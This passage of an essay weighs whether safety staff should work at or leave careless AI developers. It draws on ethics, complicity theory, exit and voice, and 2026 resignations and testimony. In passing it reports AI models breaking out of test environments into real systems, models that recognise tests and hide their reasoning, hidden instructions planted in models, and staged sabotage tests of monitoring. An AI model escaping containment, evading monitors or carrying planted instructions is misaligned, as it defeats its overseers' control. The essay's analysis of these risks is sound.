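If a team stays out of product work and publicity, *a* and *l* are both small, so even a very low *f* is enough to make the net effect positive. The gain may still be too small to justify taking the job if the same people could remove more risk elsewhere.

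### Why the first ten may matter more

On Jurkovic's logarithmic curve, average and marginal effects can be far apart because every tenfold increase in the field removes the same 4 points of risk. Growing from 10 people to 100 removes as much risk as growing from 100 to 1,000, so the first 90 people added remove ten times as much risk per person as the next 900. The curve also implies that growing from one person to ten removed 4 points, which is hard to believe and suggests that the curve is unreliable for very small numbers.

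The commenter proposed the rule of 5–10% per doubling for the whole field, but applying it inside a single company gives a similar pattern. If *r* is 20%, growing a safety team from 10 people to 20 removes between 1 and 2 percentage points of risk. Adding ten people to a team of 200, about the size of OpenAI's, removes between 0.07 and 0.14 points, about one-fourteenth as much.

A plausible reason for this pattern is that the first few people can take the easiest measures, such as reviewing past AI activity, while the next ten can only refine those measures or try harder ones that leaders may refuse.

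The first hire is probably an exception. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, predicts in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (80,000 Hours, recorded July 2025) that anyone who joins a company with nobody working on safety will have a terrible time. A commenter on Taylor's estimate argued similarly about the whole field that a brilliant researcher might have no chance of solving the problem alone, but an organisation built around that person might. Returns may therefore rise over the first few hires, as they become a team, and fall afterwards, so a single safety researcher at a careless company could achieve much less than a tenth of what ten would.

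Shlegeris exempts Anthropic from the argument because of diminishing returns. In a reply under *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris usually advises unhappy safety staff to stay at a company that has very few of them, depending on their skills. Shlegeris thinks Anthropic already has many people who will try to put reasonable safety techniques in place, so one more adds much less. Shlegeris adds that working there might still make sense, especially for research that other companies can use. Such research falls outside *r* × *f* as defined here, because most of its benefit arises at those other companies.

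Karnofsky would send more people to the responsible companies than this reasoning might suggest. His rule of thumb is that eight or nine of every ten talented safety-focused people should go to the most responsible company they can think of, and one or two should go elsewhere. People do better work among like-minded colleagues, and if more than half of the best people went to the worst companies, being careful would no longer help a company recruit.

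The two positions are closer than they look. If 10% to 20% of the field's roughly 600 technical workers went to less responsible companies, those 60 to 120 people could form at least six teams of ten. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, combined the two views by suggesting that each project should first have a minimum number of people who can raise concerns, and that after that people could go where they would thrive.

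### Other careless developers

The formula covers the risk from one company. If several companies are careless, preventing a catastrophe at one of them achieves less, because another may cause one anyway.

Suppose five companies each have an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one causes one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A team that cuts its own company's risk from 20% to 19% lowers the total risk by only 0.41 percentage points, because its success matters only if the other four companies avoid catastrophe, which has a 41% chance. If all five companies had such a team, the total risk would fall by about 2.1 percentage points.

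The companies' risks are unlikely to be independent, because they train their systems in similar ways. In the extreme case, a single flaw in those methods would cause a catastrophe at all five companies or at none. A team would then achieve nothing by protecting only its own employer, but would achieve far more than the formula gives if it found the flaw and persuaded the other four to fix it. Acceleration is multiplied in a similar way, since rivals may be quicker to copy a technique that makes models more useful than one that makes them safer.

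All of this assumes that one catastrophe anywhere is enough, which Karnofsky disputes. He expects well-behaved AI systems to help detect and stop the bad ones if they have most of the computing power and do most of the world's work, much as police usually contain criminals despite being more constrained. On this view, making one more company's systems trustworthy helps even if others remain careless. Wiblin objected that the most reckless company might also have the best model, partly because it spends the least on safeguards. Karnofsky conceded that his argument depends on the careless companies being behind. A safety team is therefore worth most at a careless company in the lead, because well-behaved systems elsewhere would be least able to contain that company's AI.

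How much risk a small team removes also depends on the kind of safeguard it works on. Karnofsky imagines ten companies with equally capable models. If three of them make their models impossible to steal, a government that wants one will steal it from another company, so the world gains little until all ten are secure. Protection against sabotage helps even when only some companies have it. If attackers have planted hidden instructions in seven of the ten companies' models, the other three are still reliable, and customers can switch to them. At a careless company with many careless rivals, ten safety staff might therefore do more good by checking that nobody has tampered with the model than by guarding it against theft.

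Some people who are more pessimistic than Karnofsky would put *f* near zero however many companies there were. They think the chance of success stays almost flat until developers have done nearly everything right, and then rises steeply. A small team's work would make no difference unless its company was already close to that threshold, which an unconcerned developer would not be. Karnofsky says he has tried and failed to understand this view. It seems to require that almost any flaw in an AI system's aims leads to an attempt at takeover, but he thinks a system could have many flawed aims and still do useful work, as people do.

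### Why the estimates deserve little weight

Every estimate in this literature rests on someone's judgement of how much safety research helps, which the student who built the calculator writes that nobody has measured. Two of the estimates also use the same 5% figure. The student took it from the comment on Taylor's post, where the commenter had assumed it only to show how the arithmetic would work, so the later estimate is not independent support for the earlier one.

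The mistaken Samotsvety figure made one input wrong by a factor of 33, but the student's conclusion still held, as the person who reported the error noted. This does little to support the conclusion, which was never very sensitive to the inputs. With 90 billion lives at stake, almost any positive chance of helping comes out as worth millions of dollars. Karnofsky warned about such calculations in 2011, long before joining Anthropic, arguing that people should adjust estimates built from guesses heavily towards what they would have expected without them.

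Multiplying separate guesses also gives the wrong answer when the inputs are correlated. Leaders who ignore warnings are part of what makes a company dangerous, and they also leave a safety team less room to work. Suppose a company is equally likely to be tolerant, with *r* at 10% and *f* at 10%, or obstructive, with *r* at 30% and *f* at zero. The averages are still 20% and 5%, which multiply to 1 percentage point. But the team removes 1 point at the tolerant company and nothing at the obstructive one, so the true average reduction is half a point.

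A person's work may also do more harm than good. A commenter on the student's post called this the biggest thing missing from the model, and the student suggested modeling it as, for example, a 90% chance that doubling the field cuts risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises risk by 10%. The expected cut is then 8%. Karnofsky is much less sure that the work helps, and puts the chance that one person's work does good only slightly above 50%, counting every effect on the long-term future. Karnofsky mentions hearing many stories of people who did great safety work but badly annoyed a colleague. Wiblin preferred about 60% for effects over the next few decades. If a person's work either removes or adds 1 point of risk, the expected cut is 0.2 points at a 60% chance of doing good and 0.02 points at 51%.

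Karnofsky points out that someone can doubt one person's work and still be confident in the field, because individual errors partly cancel when many people work on different things. A team of ten following a single plan gets much less of that benefit.

People making career decisions have a reason to prefer some estimates to others. Taylor wanted to know whether new evidence could undermine a commitment to AI safety, and the student was choosing between safety work and starting a business to fund donations. Both tried to compensate by making assumptions they considered unfavourable to safety work, such as slow progress in AI. But a cautious estimate of the benefit doesn't make up for leaving out the harm. Taylor's post also left it out, and one commenter listed ways in which safety research might backfire, including by giving decision-makers a false sense of safety.

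People already working at the companies have money at stake as well. Karnofsky's wife co-founded Anthropic and holds a lot of equity in it, and he told Wiblin that listeners should take this into account and shouldn't simply trust people who work at AI companies. People who have resigned can be biased in the opposite direction, since they have a reason to believe that staying would have achieved nothing.

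### What could be measured

A company could measure part of *f* by staging fake sabotage. Testers would have an AI agent attempt harmless versions of dangerous actions, such as copying a file that stands in for the model, and count how often the safety team's measures caught it. Suppose the measures cover 60% of internal AI use and catch half of the attempts there, and someone acts in time on two-thirds of those caught. The measures would then stop 20% of attempts. If sabotage of this kind accounted for a quarter of the company's total risk, *f* would be 5%. The one-quarter figure would still be a judgement, and a capable system might recognise the test. But people could debate each estimate separately. Repeating the test with the measures switched off would show how much of the protection the team had added.

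A company can also estimate how much its safety team accelerated development. It can use its records to list which of the team's techniques went into its products, then ask the product engineers how long they would have needed to build the same things. The answers would be rough, but probably good enough to distinguish a speedup of a day from one of a month.

Researchers could test the claim about diminishing returns by comparing companies before and after their safety teams changed size. They would record which safeguards were running six months before and after the change, and whether anyone had taken over abandoned work. A team that grows from three people to ten would be more informative than one that grows from 200 to 207. Leaders often enlarge a safety team because of an incident that would have changed the company's conduct anyway, so the best cases would be teams whose size changed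 for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a company-wide hiring freeze.

Before a company expanded its safety team, forecasters with no job or shares at stake could estimate how many serious incidents it would have over the next year with and without the expansion. Only the forecast for the option the company chose could be checked, and incidents short of a takeover are an imperfect guide to takeover risk. Still, a record of these forecasts would show whether the people who expect the most from small teams tend to predict incident counts accurately.

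## Whether staying can be wrong even if it lowers risk

Suppose safety staff do make a catastrophe less likely by working at an unconcerned developer. A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, would then mainly ask whether they could lower the risk further somewhere else. Other people would hesitate to endorse staying, because the staff are taking part in something they themselves believe is wrong. The job might also change the staff until they no longer believe it is wrong.

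### George the chemist

Bernard Williams published the best-known case of this kind in 1973, in a book he wrote with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, a shortened version for students from God and the Good Life, describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he can't find work, and the strain of his wife's job is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research on chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older chemist isn't keen on it either, but he says the laboratory will carry on without George. The job would go to a rival without George's scruples, who would probably push the research harder.

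Utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that seeks the greatest total well-being, tells George to take the job. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), Williams denied that he was calling this answer wrong and using it to refute the theory, though readers often assume he was. In a companion case, a captain is about to have twenty villagers killed but will free nineteen if a visitor named Jim shoots one. Williams supposed that the utilitarian was right that Jim should shoot. He also did not claim that some acts are forbidden whatever the consequences, or that integrity is one more good to add to the total.

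Williams objected to how utilitarians reach their answer. They compare the harm George's research would do with the harm the rival's would do, and tell George to choose the smaller. Williams thought that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, and that their actions should come from their own deepest commitments, which he called integrity. A man would lose his integrity if he gave up his opposition to chemical weapons whenever someone else's plans changed which choice did less harm. Williams therefore leaves George's choice open, but he doesn't think George can settle it just by comparing himself with the rival.

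Consequentialists have a good reply. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* asks whether the cause of a famine, drought or government graft, matters when someone is deciding whether to send money for relief. The people who are starving need the food either way. Similarly, George's refusal to work on a chemical weapon does nothing for its victims. The handout also suggests separating how wrong an act is from how much blame the person deserves. On that view, George's refusal could be a mistake even if he doesn't deserve much blame for it.

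A consequentialist could also count the job's effects on George, who might be miserable there. Williams thought this reply was confused if George would be miserable only because he believed he had done wrong, since a consequentialist who thinks George did right has to regard that feeling as irrational. This objection would not apply if the job made George care less about chemical weapons, because he would then do different work.

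A safety researcher's position differs from George's in ways that mostly favour staying. George would do the harmful research himself, and could do good only by pursuing it less eagerly than his rival would. The safety researcher tries to limit the harm, does more good by doing the job better, and doesn't have to hide that aim from the employer. George would be acting against his deepest commitment, while someone committed to preventing an AI catastrophe may be acting on theirs. But George has a better excuse for taking the job because he badly needs the money, whereas Rogero argues that anyone good enough for a machine-learning research job at a leading AI company could do high-quality research elsewhere.

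The worried engineer in a capabilities job is in a position much closer to George's. A consequentialist would take the harm the engineer does and subtract the harm the next hire would have done anyway, which can turn a net loss into a net gain. Someone who holds engineers responsible for all the harm they personally do would not subtract it. Williams would have distrusted both ways of counting, but because they differ, people can agree on every fact about a job and still disagree about whether to take it.

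### Complicity in three jobs

In a 2013 book, Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin developed a more detailed account of taking part in other people's wrongs. Their 2017 summary of the book, *On complicity and compromise*, defines complicity as a secondary causal, or potentially causal, contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. They call people who commit the wrong together "co-principals", each of whom bears full responsibility.

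An unconcerned developer wrongs everyone by exposing them to a serious risk of catastrophe without their agreement, even if the catastrophe never happens. The leaders who decide how much risk to take are mainly responsible for that wrong. Joe Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, even though he thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living human.

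Employees can be complicit without sharing their leaders' aims. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, apply Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity to doctors at commercial fertility clinics. Under this account, doctors are complicit in a wrongful practice if they contribute to it voluntarily and know, or ought to know, that they are contributing and that the practice is wrong.

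How much blame a complicit person deserves depends on several factors. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a guide to the book, gives their formula, which in simpler letters is:

**blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)**

*R* is the person's responsibility, which depends on how freely they acted and how much they knew. *B* is how bad the wrong is, *C* is the size of the contribution, and *S* is how far the person shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *R* multiplies both terms, so someone with no responsibility, such as a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint, bears no blame. Well-paid AI researchers can rarely claim that they were forced to act.

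A contribution counts for more if it is central to the wrong, close to the harm or hard to reverse. It is "essential" if the wrong could not have happened without it in any similar situation, and "potentially essential" if only some routes to the wrong required it. A second assassin who waits in case the first one misses makes a potentially essential contribution. A replaceable engineer's contribution is also less than essential, but it still counts. *An ethical defense of safer supply* describes a stricter rival account by the philosopher Gregory Mellema, under which someone who sells a murderer a gun is complicit even if the murderer could easily have bought one elsewhere.

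The scores below, for three people at the same company, are invented and use a scale from 0 to 1. *R* and *B* are both set at 1 for all three.

| Job | Contribution (*C*) | Shared purpose (*S*) | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher who reviews internal AI activity | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Safety spokesperson who vouches for the company | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Capabilities engineer who wants the company to win the race | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

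The safety researcher contributes a little, through whatever speed-up or reassurance the work provides. There is even an argument for scoring that contribution at zero. *An ethical defense of safer supply* cites two philosophers who argue that needle exchanges are not complicit in drug use even if drug use is wrong, at least if it is wrong because of the harm it causes. Reviewing AI activity seems similar. But if the company cannot use a new model until the researcher has finished an evaluation, the researcher's approval is close to essential. Safety staff who control a required step are therefore more complicit than advisers if they approve a model they should have stopped.

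Whether a spokesperson is wrong to stay depends almost entirely on honesty. 80,000 Hours guesses that working to secure powerful AI systems is beneficial no matter how irresponsible the company is, but that working in such a company's communications department is not. A spokesperson who accurately describes what the safety team can and can't stop might score about as low as the researcher. One who has watched leaders refuse the team's requests and still tells legislators that the risk is under control helps the company avoid pressure to change. Stanbury and colleagues treat active concealment as adding to a person's responsibility.

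The engineer may be more than complicit. In the guide's examples, a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm contributes to its later misuse, but consultants who install a tracking system for an oppressive regime are co-principals. An engineer who trains the company's most advanced model seems closer to the consultants. A worried engineer who didn't share the company's purpose would score 0.6 instead of 1.1, still six times the safety researcher's score.

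None of these scores determines whether the person should quit. Stanbury and colleagues explain that complicity always counts against someone, but whether they are to blame overall depends on how they respond to it. They could challenge the practice, reduce their own part in it, or openly justify their position while raising concerns as best they can, so long as the response is more than token. Lepora and Goodin wrote about aid agencies that help supply a warlord because people would otherwise starve. They accept that this may be the lesser evil, but they want the agencies to admit that it is an evil rather than excuse it by citing their good intentions.

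### Arendt on the lesser evil

In her 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt discussed Germans who served the Nazi regime and said they had chosen the lesser evil. She answered that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil". She also held that obedience in politics is support, whatever the official privately thinks, and that totalitarian governments deliberately get officials to accept lesser evils to accustom them to evil as such (the latter passage is reproduced on the quotation site WIST, 2021).

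Arendt admired those who refused to take part, though she did not think they expected to improve the world. In a passage reprinted in *Xu Zhangrun vs. Tsinghua University* (Barmé, 2019), she writes that they refused because they could not otherwise have gone on living with themselves. Their reason is close to Williams's concern with integrity, and a consequentialist can ask the same question about the victims.

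Luban (2022), in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, tests Arendt's position against the lives of two lawyers who held posts in the Third Reich. Helmuth James von Moltke opposed the Nazis and died as a martyr of the resistance. Bernhard Lösener, a Nazi by conviction, was the Interior Ministry's legal specialist on the persecution of the Jews and helped draft the Nuremberg Laws, but later claimed to have fought the persecution in secret. Luban holds that both men saved lives and concludes that Arendt's claims are "too stark and too simple". These two cases can show that some people do good by staying, but they are too few to show how often that happens.

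Luban still takes the moral dangers of staying seriously. An official may lose the ability to tell right from wrong, and may make the regime's conduct look normal to colleagues who see a decent person working there every day. Shiller hoped that capabilities researchers would take the danger more seriously if they had lunch with a worried colleague. Luban's point suggests they might worry less instead, because the colleague continues to work there. The effect probably depends on what the colleague says to them.

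Arendt's case has limits as a comparison for AI companies. The Nazi state persecuted and murdered people on purpose, and Lösener's ordinary duties were part of the persecution. An unconcerned AI developer risks a disaster it does not want, and its leaders may believe the risk is small. Its employees can resign and criticise it publicly without fearing for their lives, and those who stay and keep objecting are doing more than obeying.

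Her prediction about forgetting doesn't depend on any of this. Suppose leaders want to skip a four-week safety test and the team persuades them to allow two weeks. That is better than nothing, but if the next negotiation starts from two weeks, the team may soon be defending one week and considering it a success.

### Whether the job changes people's views

Arendt was more disturbed by friends who sincerely came to agree with the Nazis almost overnight than by people who pretended to agree out of fear. Rogero makes a much milder version of this charge against AI companies, under the heading "You Will Be Assimilated". He argues that pressure to advance the technology can distort everything employees "think, do, and say", and cites Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who noticed the effect firsthand. Rogero thinks the pressure distorts the choice of research even more. That could happen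 without anyone changing their mind, if managers mostly approve projects that help with the next model.

Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted also warned against these jobs, because employees may change their minds through social influence rather than for reasons they would endorse. In the 2023 version of its guide, 80,000 Hours described this as the risk of changing your mind without ever hearing an argument you would now accept. It advised people who are unusually sensitive to incentives and social pressure not to work at a leading AI company at all. It thought a complete reversal of someone's views was unlikely, because the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks. That reason doesn't apply to an unconcerned developer, where most colleagues would encourage safety staff to worry less.

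Money can keep people in a job even if their views don't change. Pay at AI companies often rewards staff for staying, at least for the first few years, and 80,000 Hours reports that some people leave later than they think they should. Someone who receives $2 million in shares in four equal yearly parts would give up $1.5 million by leaving after the first year. Owning shares also gives staff a financial reason not to support anything that would lower the company's value, such as a long delay.

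Safety staff could refuse the shares. In a discussion under Carlsmith's post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one commenter particularly wanted Carlsmith to have as few visible conflicts of interest as possible. A counterargument was that a warning is more credible when it goes against the speaker's financial interest. The person who raised this counterargument thought it mattered little when speaking to the public, who would be better served by someone clearly free of such ties. So shares might damage an internal researcher's credibility less than a spokesperson's.

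These warnings rest on testimony, not on measurements of the same people before and after they joined. Comparing employees with outsiders would not be enough because, as 80,000 Hours notes, staff are selected for their belief in the company's decisions. The 394 OpenAI employees who signed the pacing petition show that concern can survive inside a company, but the petition doesn't show how many of their colleagues lost it. A better study would ask people to estimate takeover risk when they received a job offer and again each year afterwards. It would include those who declined the offer, since news about AI changes everybody's estimates. If the average estimate fell from 20% to 10% among people who joined but stayed at 20% among people who declined, the job would be the likely cause.

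Even that result would not show that the job had made anyone's judgement worse. Employees see how the systems fail and what the safeguards catch, and some will have been too worried before they saw this. Their colleagues may also have good arguments. Carlsmith plans to keep in touch with people who hold a variety of views, but refuses to rule out in advance learning something that would bring Carlsmith's views closer to those of other Anthropic staff. This seems right, since a researcher whose estimate of the risk could only go up would be a poor judge of it. The useful test is whether the person can name the evidence or argument that changed their mind, and whether it persuades a well-informed friend who doesn't work there.

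### How much these reasons count

A rule against knowingly contributing to the company's wrong would forbid too much, because it would cover outside researchers whose published techniques the company uses and evaluators whose presence reassures the public. In Williams's other case, the villagers beg Jim to accept the captain's offer. It isn't possible to ask everyone an AI company puts at risk, but most of them would presumably want someone careful to check what its systems do. They would have much less reason to want someone to persuade their government that the company was safe.

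Complicity is a fairly weak reason for the safety researcher to leave, provided the work lowers the risk. It is a stronger reason for the capabilities engineer, who should want the extra good they do to exceed all the harm the job does, not just the harm beyond what the next hire would do. In 2023, 80,000 Hours was unsure whether jobs that advance capabilities might be impermissible even when they do more good than harm. It said the question is complicated by the fact that many value systems treat failing to prevent a catastrophe as about as bad as causing one. The spokesperson comes closest to facing a flat prohibition, and should refuse to mislead the public about the danger even if that means losing the job.

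Carlsmith thinks someone can rightly work at a company that does more harm than good if their work there does good. Carlsmith thinks this is true of several safety-focused people at institutions more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and believes that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing or playing an important role in human extinction. Before joining, Carlsmith published these views, agreed with the company on what its communications staff would have to approve, and planned to live in a way that would make leaving affordable.

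Such precautions matter more than usual here because the person's own judgement may change. Someone who has gradually accepted the company's view will probably think that they used to be naive. Safety staff who write down their estimate of the risk and their grounds for leaving before they start should therefore give a copy to a friend whose income doesn't depend on the company. A year later, the friend can ask what changed their mind.

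## When leaving does more good than staying

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a declining organisation can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. When people leave, managers learn that something is wrong but not what it is. People who complain can explain the problem, but this takes effort, and managers may treat them as disloyal.

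A complaint has more force if the listener thinks the person might leave, but actually leaving ends both the threat and the complaints. Hirschman's example was a publicly funded school in decline. The parents who care most about quality are the first to move their children to private schools, and they are also best able to explain where the school is failing. The school loses its most useful critics and has little financial reason to improve.

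Safety staff at an unconcerned developer have little leverage when they threaten to leave, because a company fears losing only the people it wants to keep. When most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023, their departure could have brought the company to a halt. If ten people whom the leaders regard as a minor nuisance made the same threat, the leaders might be relieved. Hirschman noticed something similar in Latin America, where rulers encouraged their political opponents to go into voluntary exile. If leaving such a company does good, it will mostly be through what the person tells outsiders, what they do next, or the harm they stop doing.

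### Ways to leave and ways to object

| Choice | What the company loses | What outsiders learn | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving quietly | one person's work and arguments | nothing | most of the leavers Shlegeris has talked to |
| Leaving with a public statement | the same, and some reputation | the person's reasons | Jan Leike in 2024, Jacob Coxon in 2026 |
| Leaving as a group | enough people to delay its work | that the concern is widespread | OpenAI staff threatened this in 2023, in support of Altman |
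| Leaving to found a rival | staff, and later customers | how the founders think a company should behave | Anthropic in 2021 |
| Speaking out while staying | some reputation | the reasons of someone with current knowledge | the pacing petition of July 2026 |

Shlegeris wrote in the comments on *Ten people on the inside* that most of the people he had talked to who left over their employer's lack of caution had not directly criticised it. A quiet exit barely hurts an unconcerned developer, so it makes sense only if the next job is better or the present one does harm.

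A whole team that leaves together sends a stronger message than members who leave one at a time, but it also ends the company's safety work in a day. The last people to leave give up less than the first, because one safety researcher working alone can achieve little. If eight members of a team of ten have decided to leave, the other two have a good reason to go with them.

### The founding of Anthropic

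Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI and started the company in 2021, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). One of them, Dario Amodei, had already seen a deal with Microsoft take precedence over Altman's agreement to a list of safety demands. At their own company, the founders no longer had to persuade anyone above them.

Founding a rival gave Anthropic's founders influence over OpenAI that employees rarely have. For example, Amodei's promise of embedded evaluators led Altman to promise the same within a day, though OpenAI later delivered something narrower. Anthropic also gave people who left OpenAI later somewhere to go, including Leike, who works there now.

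The obvious drawback of founding Anthropic is that it put a second company in the race. Fortune describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing fiercely while both prepare to sell shares to the public, and recent critics of the race name Anthropic as readily as OpenAI. Nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved if Anthropic's founders had stayed, so it is unclear whether their exit lowered the risk. Most safety staff could not do the same anyway, because they could not raise the money or recruit the people to train a leading model.

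### The OpenAI departures of 2024

Several safety staff left OpenAI in 2024, and commenters on *Ten people on the inside* disagreed about how many had done so in protest. One thought that only one or two people had ever quit a leading company to protest poor safety policies. Another counted about six who had criticized OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler. They disagreed partly about what counts as leaving in protest. One person who had left wrote that distrust of OpenAI's leaders had been a significant reason but its safety policies had not, because it is really hard to know which policies to put in place now.

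The clearest result of these departures was that OpenAI ended its secret non-disparagement agreements in May 2024, so everyone who has left since has been freer to talk. The agreements had turned public exits into quiet ones, much as exile did for the rulers Hirschman described. Because anyone who signed had agreed to stay silent, the public could learn of the terms only from someone who had refused to sign or was willing to break the agreement.

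Unlike a demand for slower development, this successful complaint was about a document, so outsiders could check it, and OpenAI could fix the problem quickly without delaying a product. Leike's complaint about compute led only to a public admission from Altman, and by then the team had been disbanded.

The departures also produced a group of well-informed outside critics. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, journalists quoted Adler, among others. Anyone assessing the 2024 resignations after only a few months would have missed this.

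### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation in a series of posts on X. His job was to make models more capable through pretraining, but ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) called him a former safety researcher when he appeared on television that Sunday. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, with only the last four months at Anthropic, and he gave up his equity when he left.

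Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who see the dangers carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone, and said he was leaving the industry altogether.

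Fortune reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the count at 169 million views by September 13, 28 times the figure for Leike's resignation. One person can account for several views, but the difference is still very large.

Some of the response came from inside Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who had called xAI's conduct reckless a year earlier, wrote that human extinction could happen in the next few years. According to paddo, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

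Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that the posts led dozens of members of Congress to call for urgent action, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans. One Republican, Anna Paulina Luna, wanted a special session. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Others suggested a mandatory "kill switch" or a new select committee.

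Very little followed that month. The House had four working days left before the November election, and its Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency. Some House Democrats tried to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A week after Coxon's posts, there were three bills, none with a timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Republican senators then blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

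No frontier AI bill had become law by December 4, but the proposals had become more serious. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican backer.

### Coxon's effect and the effect of the rogue agents

Much of this had begun before Coxon resigned, so the resignation cannot account for all of it. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations in response. The FRONTIER Act, an early version of one of the three December bills, already had a bill number when *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described it on July 27. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) counted eleven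 AI bills that had passed House committees over the summer without reaching the floor. Two days after Coxon's Tuesday night posts on X, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week, so they had almost certainly started work on it before the posts.

The incidents also explain much of what followed. Amodei published an essay calling for slower development four days after Coxon resigned. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that the essay attributed his change of mind to AI systems beginning to help build their successors and to the attack on Hugging Face, not to the resignation. In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October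 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The same month, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue", a phrase that echoes the incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

The immediate reaction is the best evidence that Coxon made a difference. Luna and Sanders spoke up within about a day, and Solender traces the frenzy to Coxon's posts and his colleagues' replies. Coxon may also have helped shift public attention, which moved in September from hacking to the loss of human control over AI, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But that shift is hard to attribute to one person, since OpenAI's agents on the German wiki had made the news four days before the resignation and Anthropic disclosed another break-in the day after it.

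Coxon probably led some politicians to speak out weeks or months earlier than they would have, and made it easier for them to talk about extinction. Whether he made any law more likely is much less clear. Researchers could partly answer this by reading the reasons each bill's sponsors have given, and counting how many mention the resignation and how many mention Hugging Face.

Coxon's case also shows that extreme warnings can backfire. An anonymous senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Coxon had given up equity and a career, which is good evidence of sincerity but not evidence that the forecast is right, and a legislator has no way to check the forecast.

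### Kokotajlo's testimony

On September 30, 2026, about two years after leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley. He said he resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly and because he wanted to speak more freely about the industry (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo, 2026).

He told the senators that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to automate AI research itself, with about a 50% chance of success by the end of 2028. If they succeeded, people would depend on AI systems' explanations to know what was going on. He also thought misaligned systems would become harder to catch, because they increasingly recognise tests, reveal less of their reasoning and are getting better at hacking.

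Kokotajlo recommended that the government force AI companies to be much more open, since OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on the premises. He also recommended that the government make the companies move computing power away from AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half their compute for this research, and suggested 10% as an example. That would cut research compute by four-fifths and nearly double the compute for everything else, including safety work and customers.

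Kokotajlo told a Senate committee that the government should take away four-fifths of OpenAI's research compute, which he could hardly have said as an employee. But his testimony also shows that he had lost inside knowledge in the two years since he left. His most telling evidence of how people at OpenAI work now was a public statement by Dan Selsam, a researcher still there, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

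It is too early to say what the testimony achieved. The SAFE AI Act would let a federal body limit the inputs used to develop the most advanced models, which could include compute. That is close to Kokotajlo's second recommendation, but others were already discussing pacing, and no public evidence connects the bill to the hearing.

### Pacing the Frontier

The largest recent case of AI staff speaking out without quitting is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures when it came out on July 28 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and now has 1,171. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC7, 2026) described the letter as coming after OpenAI's security incident.

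The signatories said they turned to the government instead of their employers because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the technical or political means to slow everyone at once. Coordinating a slowdown also carries legal risk. After Amodei and Altman endorsed one in September, four subscribers to AI products sued several companies, alleging that they broke antitrust law by coordinating it.

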